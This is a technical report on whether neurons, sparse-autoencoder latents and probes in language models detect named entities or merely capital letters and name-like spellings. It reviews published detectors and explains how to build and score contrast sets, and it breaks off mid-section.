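# Contrast Sets for Separating Entity Status from Capitalization and Name-Likeness in Language Models

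## Named entities, capital letters and the problem of telling them apart

A named entity is a particular person, place, organization or other thing that people refer to by a name. Researchers who study the inside of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have often reported components that seem to detect named entities. Suppose a neuron, one unit of such a network, responds strongly to "Paris", "Microsoft" and "Obama" but not to "river", "quickly" or "of". It may detect named entities, capital letters, or strings that look like names. All three explanations fit these examples equally well, and they usually continue to fit in ordinary English prose, because most English names begin with a capital and many of them look like names.

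Choosing between the explanations requires text in which the properties don't always occur together. A contrast set is a group of closely matched inputs that differ in a chosen property. One of the smallest possible examples is the pair "flights to Paris" and "flights to paris", which refer to the same city and differ only in the capital letter.

Collecting more examples that activate the neuron is a poor substitute for a contrast set. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. On text from the website Quora, one neuron's top sentences were all questions about what a song meant. On Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences opened with dates and reported events, and on novels they showed a third pattern. Across four text collections, the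 average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns, each convincing if seen alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to inspecting only the inputs with the highest activations. Such a list leaves out inputs that don't activate the neuron, so someone reading it wouldn't notice if the neuron failed to respond to "paris".

### How annotators mark entities

Testing a claim about entities requires text in which people have already marked them. One widely used collection of English and German news comes from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. They illustrate the marking with a short sentence:

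| U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organization | outside | person | outside | outside | location |

Each marked stretch is an entity mention, text that refers to a named entity in its context. Its label, a category from the annotation scheme, is its entity type. A word, or piece of a word, has entity status if it belongs to an entity mention, whatever its spelling. The "the" in "Catherine the Great" has entity status, although it is lowercase and one of the most common words in English. *Universal NER* (Mayhew, Blevins and colleagues, 2023), a multilingual annotation project, gives this name as an example of one that contains words other than proper nouns. The project's scheme tags every word, with one kind of tag for the first word of a mention, another for the words that continue it, and a third for words outside any mention.

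Whether a string names an entity depends on context, and its spelling is often misleading. Mayhew and colleagues used annotation software that can copy a label to every identical string in a document, and they warn that this can cause mistakes. For example, "US" is a country in "The US economy" but a pronoun in the all-caps "BUY US LUNCH". The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2008) treat "god" as a name in "If you believe in god" and as a common noun in "he felt like he was a god". The guidelines also say that transcripts of speech may lack capitals, so annotators cannot rely on capitalization.

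Annotation schemes also differ in what they mark. The CoNLL-2003 data have four types: persons, organizations, locations and a miscellaneous class that includes events and adjectives such as "Italian". Universal NER keeps only the first three. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 22 languages and kept the same three types, dropping whatever annotators had labeled "other". A neuron that fires on "Italian" is therefore correct under CoNLL-2003 but not under Universal NER. The ACE guidelines also count pronouns and descriptions ("the guy wearing a blue shirt") as mentions, whereas the other two schemes mark only names. Anyone who claims that a neuron detects entities has to specify which scheme's definition they are using.

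### Tokens, activations and detectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name may be split into several. "Paris" and "paris" are usually different tokens, so a model can treat them alike only if it has learned from its training text that they are related. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In most current models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The first word of a sentence is therefore a hard case, because the model has little context to use there.

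A neuron is one position in those lists, and it "fires" when its value is high. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use two other tools. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a token has entity status. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations with a few active components out of many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, and that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

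In this report, "detector" means any neuron, latent or probe output proposed as a signal of entity status or entity type. A common score for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

A probe, like a neuron, can appear to detect named entities when it is mostly responding to capital letters. If nearly every name in the training text begins with a capital, the probe can learn its labels largely from activations that encode letter case, and it will score well on similar text. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers still need to ask what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Here they also need to ask whether that information is entity status or letter case.

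### Four properties that usually occur together

"Paris" in a travel article has four properties at once: entity status, an initial capital, name-likeness and familiarity. Name-likeness means that the word's letters, parts and length resemble those of known names, regardless of letter case. Familiarity means that the model has learned about this particular city. Unlike the other three properties, familiarity depends on the model as well as the text, so two models can differ on it for the same sentence.

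Name-likeness is the least obvious of the four. *On the Strength of Character Language Models for Multilingual Named Entity Recognition* (Yu, Mayhew and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two strings that are neither real names nor real words. Even without a capital letter or a surrounding sentence, a reader guesses that "hoekstenberger" is a name and "abstractually" is not.

One word is enough to break each link:

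| Example | Entity status | Initial capital | Name-like | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" in "She flew to Paris" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "paris" in "she flew to paris" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Table" in "Table bookings close at nine" | no | yes | no | no entity to know |
| "Norlandia", an invented country, in "She flew to Norlandia" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Biscuit", a dog, in "She took Biscuit home" | yes | yes | no | no |

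Each row is a cell, one combination of properties in the contrast set. A detector of capitals responds to "Table" but not to "paris", while a detector of entity status responds to "paris" but not to "Table". "Norlandia" separates a detector of entity status from one that responds only to entities familiar to the model. "Biscuit", the name of a dog, tests whether a detector responds only to name-shaped strings, and can be paired with "She took a biscuit home". The word "biscuit" is certainly familiar to the model, but the dog is unfamiliar, and familiarity here refers to the entity rather than the word.

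Biscuit also shows that entity status doesn't settle entity type. She is a particular thing with a name, so she is a named entity in the ordinary sense, but annotators would disagree on how to label her. The Linguistic Data Consortium leaves animal names untagged. CJVT's *Named Entities*, a guide to Slovene annotation, labels pet names as persons. Mayhew and colleagues list them among the unclear cases for which annotators need special instructions. A person detector that doesn't flag Biscuit may therefore have failed, or it may have followed the Linguistic Data Consortium's rule.

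### An old correlation, and how strong it is

Engineers exploited the link between capitals and names long before anyone looked for it inside neural networks. In the late 1990s, Bikel, Miller and colleagues described in *Nymble* a statistical name-finder they had built at the research company BBN. The program searches for the most probable way to assign the words of a sentence to classes such as person, organization or "not a name". It pairs each word with one of fourteen features. Eight sort numbers into types such as dates and amounts. The rest mostly describe the word's shape: all capitals, as in "BBN", which suggests an organization; a capital and a period, as in "M.", which suggests a person's initial; an initial capital, as in "Sally"; or lowercase, as in "can".

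Another feature marks the first word of a sentence, which Bikel and colleagues included because a capital there carries no useful information. The program checks for all capitals before it checks for first position, so "BBN" at the start of a sentence is still marked as all capitals, while "Sally" is marked only as a first word. This handmade feature fixed the confusion over "Table" some two decades before researchers began to look for entity neurons in large language models. An earlier version of Nymble had received case information only indirectly, through a program that labeled parts of speech. Bikel and colleagues put it into the model directly because capitalization looked like a good predictor of names.

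Their experience with English had led them to expect capitals throughout names. They were surprised to find many lowercase words in Spanish organization and place names, such as "departamento" at the start of an organization's name and "coreana" ("Korean") inside locations. The program's F-measure, which combines the share of names found with the share of its answers that were right, was still 90 out of 100 on Spanish, compared with 93 on ordinary English and 91 on English text set entirely in capitals, where case can't distinguish names from other words. Words and their neighbors evidently carry plenty of information about entity status without case, so a model trained on text has every opportunity to learn entity status rather than just capitalization. These results don't show whether a given neuron reflects entity status.

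Yu and colleagues measured how well spelling alone identifies names in the English CoNLL-2003 news text, labeling each word only as part of a name or not. A rule that marks every capitalized word reached an F1, which weights precision and recall equally, of 79.5. If the rule caught nearly every name, about a third of the words it marked were not names. They then trained one model on the letter sequences of names and another on those of other words, and gave each test word the label of the model that assigned its letters the higher probability. This method scored 92.8 without using context. Full name-finding systems, which do use context, reached about 96.5.

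Both methods are surface baselines, which are classifiers that use only spelling, letter case or token counts, not a language model's activations. They make a high probe score hard to interpret, because a score of 92 on the same text would not be evidence that the probe had found anything beyond what a word's letters provide.

The English letter model also saw capitals, so its results mix the effects of case and name-likeness. Bengali and Arabic are more informative because they have no capitals. The same method scored 79.4 on Bengali, where the best full system reached 87.6, and 54.7 on Arabic, where the best reached 69.8. Repetition explains part of these scores, since marking only the words that had appeared in names during training scored 47.7 on Bengali and 29.3 on Arabic. The rest is substantial and can't come from capitals, so name-likeness is a separate cue that needs its own control.

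For letter case itself there are direct counts. Derczynski, Maynard and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets*, compared articles from the *Wall Street Journal* with three collections of tweets:

| Text | Names in lowercase | Names with initial capital | Names in all capitals | All words in lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 1.1% | 84.5% | 14.0% | 68.5% |
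| Tweets, MSM collection | 6.4% | 86.0% | 6.2% | 65.9% |
| Tweets, Ritter collection | 14.3% | 71.3% | 11.4% | 76.1% |
| Tweets, UMBC collection | 17.3% | 71.6% | 8.8% | 73.4% |

In the newspaper, about one name in ninety is lowercase. In the tweets the share is six to sixteen times as high, even though the overall proportion of lowercase words is nearly the same. The tweet collections are small (the UMBC one has 441 tweets), and the MSM tweets are unusually well formed, which may explain why their share is closest to the newspaper's. The collections are also more than a decade old, and phone keyboards that capitalize automatically may have changed the shares since. Still, names are almost certainly lowercase more often in tweets than in the newspaper. The same work also shows that case affects the mistakes of a name-finder trained on news. When Derczynski and colleagues ran it on the Ritter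 tweets, lowercase words made up 39.8% of the names it missed and only 4.7% of the words it wrongly marked as names.

### Where a mislabeled detector fails

A detector of capitals can pass for a detector of entities on newspaper text, where it would find almost 99% of the names. It would raise false alarms at sentence openings and on abbreviations such as "GDP", but a tester who looked mainly at strong responses to names would notice little wrong. If someone then used it to remove customers' names from chat logs before sharing them, it would miss about one name in six on text like the UMBC tweets, and nearly all the names in chats written without capitals. Name-finders trained on news have much the same problem with lowercased text.

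Users have no reason to check for this failure, because a low reading on "call maria at the clinic" looks exactly like a low reading on a sentence with no names. The same risk applies to speech transcripts that leave out capitals and to languages whose scripts have none. Mayhew and colleagues found that the lack of capitals in Chinese made names slower and harder to mark, even for human annotators. The 2026 version of Universal NER adds Hebrew, Japanese and Korean, whose scripts also lack capitals. German has the opposite problem. It capitalizes every noun, so a detector of capitals would fire on ordinary nouns as well as names.

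## Detectors of entities reported inside language models

### Labels on single neurons and latents

The simplest claim that a model contains an entity detector is a short label on one unit. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays neurons and latents from many models, lists four labels for neuron 95 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Users of the site wrote three of them and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other. They lead to different predictions about two of the test sentences above:

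| Label on the neuron | Written by | Fires on "Table" in "Table bookings close at nine"? | Fires on "paris" in "she flew to paris"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalized words | user | yes | no |
| Capitalized words related to proper names or months | user | no | no |
| Runs of capitalized names, with other symbols or words allowed between them | GPT-4 Turbo | no | no |
| Random words in sentences | user | unclear | unclear |

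Testing the neuron on a few sentences like the one about table bookings would show which of the first two labels fits better. The site marks all four labels "No Scores", so there is no measure of how well they predict the neuron's activity. None of them clearly predicts a response to "paris", so no one on the site has proposed that the neuron tracks entity status regardless of capitalization. Someone who read only the label about proper names could still easily conclude that it is an entity neuron.

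The same ambiguity appears in a larger and newer model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. Neuronpedia has two machine-written labels for a latent in layer 10. The label from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is "entities and names", while the one from OpenAI's o4-mini describes the latent as firing on capitalized fragments of names. These labels are also unscored. Neuronpedia draws its examples for this latent from 24,576 passages of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and both labels can fit such examples.

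*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels whole groups of latents. One group forms a shape with three corners. One corner is labeled as specific reference, including proper nouns, named entities, dates and locations. Another covers common nouns and abstract concepts, and the third covers pronouns and function words. The paper reports medium confidence in this reading, and many individual latents in the group have labels about quotations or punctuation instead. The contrast between proper and common nouns is also largely one of letter case, so the named-entity corner needs the same test as neuron 95.

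### Clusters of names that are also clusters of capitals

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest picture of how much names and capitals overlap inside a model. The researchers recorded activations for about 210,000 words in news sentences, using the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters. At each layer they grouped similar activations into 1,000 clusters without using labels. They then compared the clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the same category.

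In the last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag and 229 matched a letter-case class, such as words with an initial capital. Letter case was the second most common match, while a set of tags for meaning matched 96 clusters. A cluster can match several categories, and clusters of names routinely do. Human annotators who labeled a sample of the clusters marked one cluster of surnames as title case, proper noun and last name, and another cluster as title case, first word of a sentence, proper noun and person. A detector of any one of those last four properties would look correct on the second cluster.

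Clusters matched letter-case classes more often in the higher layers. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that BERT preserves case because a capital marks a named entity in English. Alternatively, BERT might group names together because of their meaning or the contexts they appear in, and the clusters would then match a letter-case class only because names have capitals.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to seven models and gives some support to this second reading. Averaged over layers, between 7% and 11% of clusters matched a letter-case class, and named entities made up more than 98% of those clusters. (The average is lower than the 23% above partly because it includes the lower layers.) One of the seven models was the uncased version of BERT, which receives only lowercased text. The 7–11% range appears to include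 this model. If it does, some clusters matched a letter-case class even though the model never received a capital letter, so the words in them must have had something else in common. A match with letter case is therefore weak evidence that a model groups words by case, and a match with "named entity" is likewise weak evidence that it groups them by entity status.

Dalvi and colleagues also looked for individual neurons and reported that 19 were enough to represent a cluster of Muslim names, compared with 74 for persons in general. They drew the negative examples for the Muslim names at random, so many were probably lowercase words, distinguishable from the names by letter case alone.

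### Probes for entity status and type before 2025

In *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022) trained probes on each layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict which tokens in the CoNLL-2003 news text belong to names. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. This comparison measures what the model gained from training, but it doesn't separate entity status from letter case, because training could have improved the model's handling of either.

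Their second experiment comes closer to a contrast set. They trained DistilBERT to sort news articles by topic, then replaced the names in the articles. Accuracy fell from 85.9% on the original text to 78.4% when random tokens replaced the names and 76.0% when other names did. Capitalization probably doesn't explain the drop from swapping one name for another, since most of the original and replacement names are capitalized. The model evidently made some use of which names appeared, but the swaps don't test whether it distinguishes names from other capitalized words.

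*Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) builds a full name-finder, EMBER, out of probes. It is meant as a practical tool for marking names while a model is generating text. One probe reads a token's activations at a single layer and predicts its entity type. A second reads attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and predicts where a mention begins and ends. EMBER then gives the whole mention the type predicted for its last token. In "New York Film Festival", for example, the first two tokens look like a place, and only the later ones show that the name refers to an event.

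With GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, adding the boundary probe to the type probe raised F1 on the CoNLL-2003 validation data from 71 to 90. On the test data, the full system scored 85, while the best specialized system scored about 95. On OntoNotes, a more varied collection with 18 types, EMBER scored 79. All these experiments used English.

Some errors occur because the model processes text from left to right. In "Harry Potter is a book title", EMBER labeled the first two words as a person because the words that identify a book come later. It correctly labeled the same name as a work of art in a second sentence that mentioned the book first, so it can use earlier context to determine entity type. Its main weakness was finding mentions, and Popovič and Färber did not test how letter case affects this.

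EMBER's evaluation included one difficult collection, WNUT2017, made up of informal online text with many new names. Its F1 fell to 35 there, or 40 for finding mentions regardless of type. The collection is hard for other systems too (a specialized one reached about 60), but EMBER fell much further behind there than on news. Lowercase names, unfamiliar names and untidy writing could all have contributed, and a single score can't separate their effects.

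### ToMMeR, a detector of mentions of any type

*ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the most extensive recent claim. It addresses EMBER's weak point by finding mentions without assigning types. ToMMeR is a small probe with about 264,000 parameters. The main version reads layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer language model from Meta. Training adjusts only the probe.

ToMMeR considers every stretch of up to 25 tokens and scores it in three steps:

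1. **Matching score.** For a pair of tokens *i* and *j*, two learned matrices convert their activations *z* into lists of 64 numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between those lists, *m*<sub>ij</sub> = cos(*W*<sub>Q</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>, *W*<sub>K</sub>*z*<sub>j</sub>). It should be high if the two tokens belong to the same mention. The two matrices account for more than 99% of the probe's parameters.
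2. **Token value.** A simple linear probe converts each token's activations into one number, *v*<sub>j</sub> = *W*<sub>V</sub>*z*<sub>j</sub>, which can indicate, for instance, that the token is likely to end a mention.
3. **Combination.** A formula with five learned weights turns these numbers into a probability that the stretch is a mention. It uses the match between the first and last tokens, the highest and lowest matches between the last token and the tokens after the first, the value of the last token, and the value of the token that follows. The following token helps to show whether "New York" is complete or continues as "New York Film Festival".

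Letter case could affect either of the first two steps. Two neighboring tokens might match because they belong to one name or because both begin with a capital, and the design gives no reason to prefer the first explanation.

#### What ToMMeR learned to call an entity

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, produced the training labels when asked for all the entities in 45,889 passages from the Pile. Morand and colleagues used only the entity boundaries from these labels. Because GPT-3.5 had missed many mentions, they ran ToMMeR on the same passages after a first round of training, added the new mentions it detected with the highest confidence, and trained it again.

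GPT-3.5's entity labels are broad and include "creepy crawlers", "fun" and "blood". A detector of capitals would fit these labels poorly, so ToMMeR is probably not just a detector of capitals. It isn't a detector of named entities either, since it should respond to "biscuit" in "She took a biscuit home" as readily as to "Biscuit" used as a dog's name. A response to lowercase "paris" would therefore be weak evidence that it recognizes a name, because it might respond to any noun there.

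#### Recall and precision

ToMMeR found 93% of the annotated mentions in 13 English collections that it had not trained on. This figure pools all the texts, about 70% of which come from two collections built mainly from Wikipedia. The unweighted average across the 13 collections is 88%. ToMMeR found 95% of the mentions in the CoNLL-2003 news text.

ToMMeR's precision, the share of its marks that are correct, was only 23% against the existing annotations. This is largely because its definition is broad, while most annotators mark only certain types and ignore mentions inside longer ones. Morand and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mini judge 10,000 of the marks, and it accepted more than 92%. Five researchers then checked 1,800 of these judgments and agreed with 87% of them. After correcting for the model's tendency to accept too many marks, the team estimated precision at about 89.5%.

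The judge's instructions followed Wikipedia's definition of an entity, which includes numbers, academic disciplines and inanimate objects such as tables. The sample answer accepts the phrase "second husband". So the estimate of roughly 90% means that ToMMeR rarely marks something that isn't an entity in this very wide sense. It doesn't measure how often ToMMeR mistakes a common noun for a named entity. On CoNLL-2003, 34% of ToMMeR's marks matched an annotated name. Allowing only one mark for each piece of text raised this to 45% but lowered recall to 86%.

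ToMMeR's recall depends partly on how a dataset defines an entity. The same probe on the same layer has a recall of 95% elsewhere but found only 42% of the mentions in ACE 2005. Morand and colleagues attribute the low figure to the annotation scheme. The scheme counts pronouns, which ToMMeR never learned to mark, and includes "the" in "the president", where ToMMeR would mark only "president".

#### Results by language

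ToMMeR's training labels and its language model are mainly English, but the team also tested it on WikiANN, a collection of Wikipedia text in many languages:

| Language | Recall | Precision against the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| German | 91.3% | 33.8% |
| French | 86.8% | 38.5% |
| Spanish | 85.3% | 34.9% |
| English | 84.2% | 33.4% |
| Chinese | 40.7% | 6.3% |

Morand and colleagues think the drop in Chinese is probably due to differences in how Llama tokenizes the text and represents its syntax. That is plausible, since Llama learned mostly from English. But Chinese is also the only language in the table without capital letters. A probe that relied heavily on capitals would probably do badly in Chinese and find most names in German, which capitalizes all nouns, and the table shows this pattern. However, a probe could also reach high recall in German without using capitals. German precision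 doesn't settle the question either, because ToMMeR marks ordinary nouns in every language.

Because one side of the comparison has only one language, the results can't separate the two explanations. Running ToMMeR on lowercased versions of the German and English texts would help, because it removes the capitals without changing the language, although it also changes the tokens.

#### Letter case, layers and agreement between models

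None of the paper's nine appendices tests letter case, but one comparison in the main results bears on it, apparently by accident. ToMMeR was attached to various models, and the only standard BERT among them is the uncased version, which doesn't receive capitals. With the probe trained further on CoNLL-2003 and a classifier added for entity types, the BERT-based system reached an F1 of 85.0, and the one based on Llama 3.2 1B, which does receive capitals, reached 84.8.

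A probe can therefore recover mentions and their types quite well from a model that has no access to letter case. The comparison is imperfect because BERT also reads the words after a mention, which may make up for the missing capitals. It also doesn't show whether the Llama version relies on capitals.

Another reason for caution is that ToMMeR was already close to its best after the first layer of Llama. Morand and colleagues conclude that signals of mentions form very early in the model. Activations at that point still depend heavily on the token itself, including its spelling and case, and the model has done little processing of the sentence's meaning. Early success would be expected if surface cues were enough for much of the task. The team compared ToMMeR with other name-finding systems, but not with a surface baseline, which would have shown how much of the task can be done from those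 cues alone.

They also trained separate probes on models with between 14 million and 15 billion parameters, and measured how much the mentions marked by different probes overlapped. They used the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared mentions divided by the combined size of the two sets. It exceeded 75% for pairs of models that read from left to right, apart from the smallest ones, and was about 10 points lower for models like BERT. They treat this as evidence that different models learn a common notion of a mention. But all the probes learned from GPT-3.5's labels, which would also push them toward agreement. Probes that had learned to use capitals would agree too, since the capitals are in the same places for every model.

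### Which entity, rather than whether there is one

Two other studies from 2025 use text in which people have marked the mentions of entities. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations distinguish different entities. One name can refer to several entities ("Georgia" is a country and an American state), and one entity can have several names (the same rugby team can appear as "Māori All Blacks" or "New Zealand Maori Rugby"). In five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, they measured whether the activations at the last token of each mention clustered by entity.

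The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1 on names that can refer to several entities, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities with several names. These figures summarize a clustering score across difficulty levels, so 0.5 doesn't mean chance as it would for an AUROC. The baselines included a fixed random vector for each distinct name and word vectors that ignore context, and the language models did markedly better than both.

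Surface cues are better controlled here than in any of the probes above. The two Georgias are spelled and capitalized identically, so only context can tell them apart. The results by layer reflect this. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, whereas ToMMeR's score barely improved after the first layer of its model. Distinguishing entities seems to require processing that marking mentions, in ToMMeR's broad sense, mostly does not. Every input was a real mention, so Sakata and colleagues did not test whether the models treat "Georgia" differently from "Table" at the start of a sentence.

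In the other study, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) try to recover a whole name from the activations at its last token. For "Eiffel tower", for example, they would insert the activations at "tower" into the same model along with a learned prompt, and the model would have to write out the full name. Models reproduced up to 65% of names from CoNLL-2003 exactly, and up to 93% when they also had the original sentence and could copy the name from it.

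For comparison, the researchers trained the best model to do the same with random sequences of three tokens. It reached only 9% without the sentence and 19% with it. They take the difference as strong evidence that language models detect entities and represent them in a special way.

The gap is large, but the random sequences differ from names in more than entity status. The researchers made each sequence end at a word boundary, but did not match the sequences to the names for capitalization or frequency. A random sequence may begin mid-word or span parts of two phrases, so the model has no obvious place to start copying. A name usually starts with a capital, which could mark where to begin. Familiarity also matters. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski found that a name's frequency in the Pile affected success more than its length in tokens did, and other researchers have reported latents that appear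 to track familiarity itself. Common phrases such as "interest rates" would make a fairer comparison, because they are frequent and form units, but are neither capitalized nor entities.

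## How to build and score a contrast set for entity status

Most of the detectors above could be responding to names or capitals, because the text used to find and test them rarely separated the two. Researchers who test language models' answers have long had the same problem with other shortcuts, and contrast sets are one remedy.

### From a model's answers to a detector's activations

The method comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts make small changes to an ordinary test example, usually ones that alter the correct answer. In one visual task, a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Changing "two similarly-colored ... dogs" to "three similarly-colored ... dogs" makes a true sentence false, but a model that relies on a shortcut may give the same answer to both sentences. Across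 ten datasets, models did worse on contrast sets than on the original tests, by as much as 25%.

Gardner and colleagues score the sets by contrast consistency, meaning that a model passes a set only if it gets every member right. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 41% of sets with four members.

Gardner and colleagues advise writing examples without looking at a model's outputs, so that the examples don't reflect that model's quirks. They estimate that 1,000 examples take roughly a person-week to write. Both points apply directly to entity detectors. Gardner and colleagues also stress that a contrast set can provide evidence against a model but can't confirm that it has the intended ability, because no set covers every similar input.

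A detector such as a neuron, latent or probe produces a number rather than an answer, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as right. For a set with two entities and two non-entities, one simple rule is that both entities must score higher than both non-entities. A detector that produced random numbers would pass one set in six on average.

A low reading on "paris" is also a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, because nobody trained the neuron to find entities. The mistake is in the label a researcher gave the neuron.

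Finally, edits that preserve the correct label, such as lowercasing "Paris", become as useful as edits that change it, because the competing explanations of a detector predict different responses to them.

### Choosing the negatives

A contrast set depends above all on its negatives, the examples the detector should not respond to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a hypothetical neuron for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, few of them refer to people, so a neuron for people in general looks like a neuron for politicians. Using only names of people who aren't politicians as negatives rules out the general people neuron, but a neuron for anything political, including "The Democratic Party", can still be mistaken for a politician neuron.

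Randomly chosen negatives are mostly lowercase words, so letter case could explain any difference between them and entities. Using capitalized words from the start of sentences rules that out, but then sentence position could explain the difference.

For two-word phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used negative examples that begin with "social" but continue differently, or end in "security" after a different first word. A neuron that responds to only one of the words can't separate the phrase from both kinds of negatives. They found many neurons that separated the phrases from these negatives almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many different unrelated phrases. A contrast set therefore can't replace checking the neurons on ordinary text.

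In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues list the features they probed for. Three of these are whether a token starts with a capital, contains one, or consists of capitals. They extracted these three from the token's spelling alone and note that a probe could predict them without context. The list has no feature for entity status. The closest is the part-of-speech tag for proper nouns, whose negatives could be any other tokens, most of them presumably lowercase. They took the proper nouns and the capitals from separate text collections, and no feature combines the two, so a neuron that responds to capitals could do well on both.

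In *PoolBench*, probe scores varied with how the negatives were made. Agarwal (2026) trained probes on three models to recognize 17 properties of passages, such as academic tone or hedging. For ten properties, the negatives came from different sources than the positives. For the other seven, a program made each negative by rewriting a positive passage to remove the wording that carried the property, keeping the two versions within 25 tokens of each other in length. Every working method scored above 0.90 AUROC on six properties, all with negatives from different sources. On five of the seven properties with rewritten negatives, scores stayed near chance.

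Agarwal attributes the low scores to limits in what the models represent. The negatives may explain part of the gap, because a probe can often tell two sources apart by topic or vocabulary. But the properties differ too, so this comparison can't show whether the negatives contribute.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) avoids that problem by scoring the same detectors on the same ten concepts with and without easy negatives. One detector was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its score fell from 0.877 to 0.756 when the only negatives were hard ones, where surface cues don't help. The paper's own tool-using system fell from 0.892 to 0.856. The score for sparse autoencoder latents barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.693. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were only 48 hard negatives in all, but the two leading systems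 went from nearly tied on the full test to 0.10 apart on the hard one.

A poorly chosen contrast can also mislabel many latents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used a common method to find reasoning latents, picking those that differ most between reasoning text and other text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the selected latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Many evidently responded to words such as "wait", which are common in written-out reasoning. The equivalent test for an entity detector is to add capitals to text that contains no names.

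### How a detector of capitals scores on ordinary text

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens with the following invented but fairly typical counts:

| | Capitalized | Lowercase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity tokens | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other tokens | 50 | 850 | 900 |

A pure capitalization detector outputs 1 for every capitalized token and 0 for every other token. It marks 95 of the 100 entity tokens, so its recall is 95%. It marks 145 tokens in total, so its precision is 95/145, or 65.5%, and its F1 is 0.78.

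A detector that responds only to capitals has a higher AUROC, 0.947. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn entity token gets a higher value than a randomly drawn other token, with ties counting as half. The entity token gets the higher value when it is capitalized and the other is not, which happens in 89.7% of draws (0.95 × 850/900). The two values are equal in another 10% of draws, which adds 0.05.

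Sampling can also inflate the F1. If the tester keeps all 100 entity tokens but draws only 100 of the others, about 5.6 of those will be capitalized. Precision rises to 94% and F1 to 0.95, although the detector hasn't changed. Gurnee and colleagues describe a real case. A neuron reached an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but in the raw counts such titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles.

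Letter case is balanced when half of the entity tokens and half of the other tokens are capitalized. The capital detector is then equally likely to give a token from either group the higher or lower value, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

The tester could get the same result from the original text by comparing tokens only with others of the same case. For this artificial detector, the AUROC would be 0.5 among capitalized tokens and 0.5 among lowercase ones. A real detector's activations vary, and with only five lowercase entity tokens, the 95% margin of error around a score of 0.5 would be about ±0.25 by the standard formula. Ordinary text contains too few lowercase names for a precise score, so the tester has to find or write more.

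### Crossing entity status with letter case

The basic design has four cells, with every combination of entity status and letter case. Using the same word in all four keeps its spelling constant apart from the capital. The sets below do this for two words, one that is also a common first name and one that doesn't look like a name:

| | Entity, capital | Entity, lowercase | Not an entity, capital | Not an entity, lowercase |
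|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mark" | A Walk With Mark | a walk with mark | A Nasty Burn Mark | a nasty burn mark |
| "Biscuit" | A Walk With Biscuit | a walk with biscuit | A Stale Ginger Biscuit | a stale ginger biscuit |

Each phrase has four words and ends with the word under test, so position is constant too. Title case, as in a headline, gives the common nouns a natural reason to be capitalized. Writing "a nasty burn Mark" would change only one letter, but an unexpected capital in the middle of a sentence is evidence that a word is a name, and a good entity detector might respond to it. However, title case also changes the surrounding words, so the measured effect of case includes the effect of capitalizing them.

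Another weakness of the phrases is that the names follow "with" and the common nouns follow a describing word, so a detector of words after "with" would pass. Gurnee and colleagues' two kinds of negatives suggest adding pairs that keep the context and change the word, such as "she flew to paris" and "she flew to safety", alongside the sets that keep the word and change the context. Many different contexts are better than a few.

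#### Effects and interaction

Let EC, EL, NC and NL stand for the detector's average activation in the four cells, where E is an entity, N is not an entity, C is capitalized and L is lowercase. Three kinds of comparison matter:

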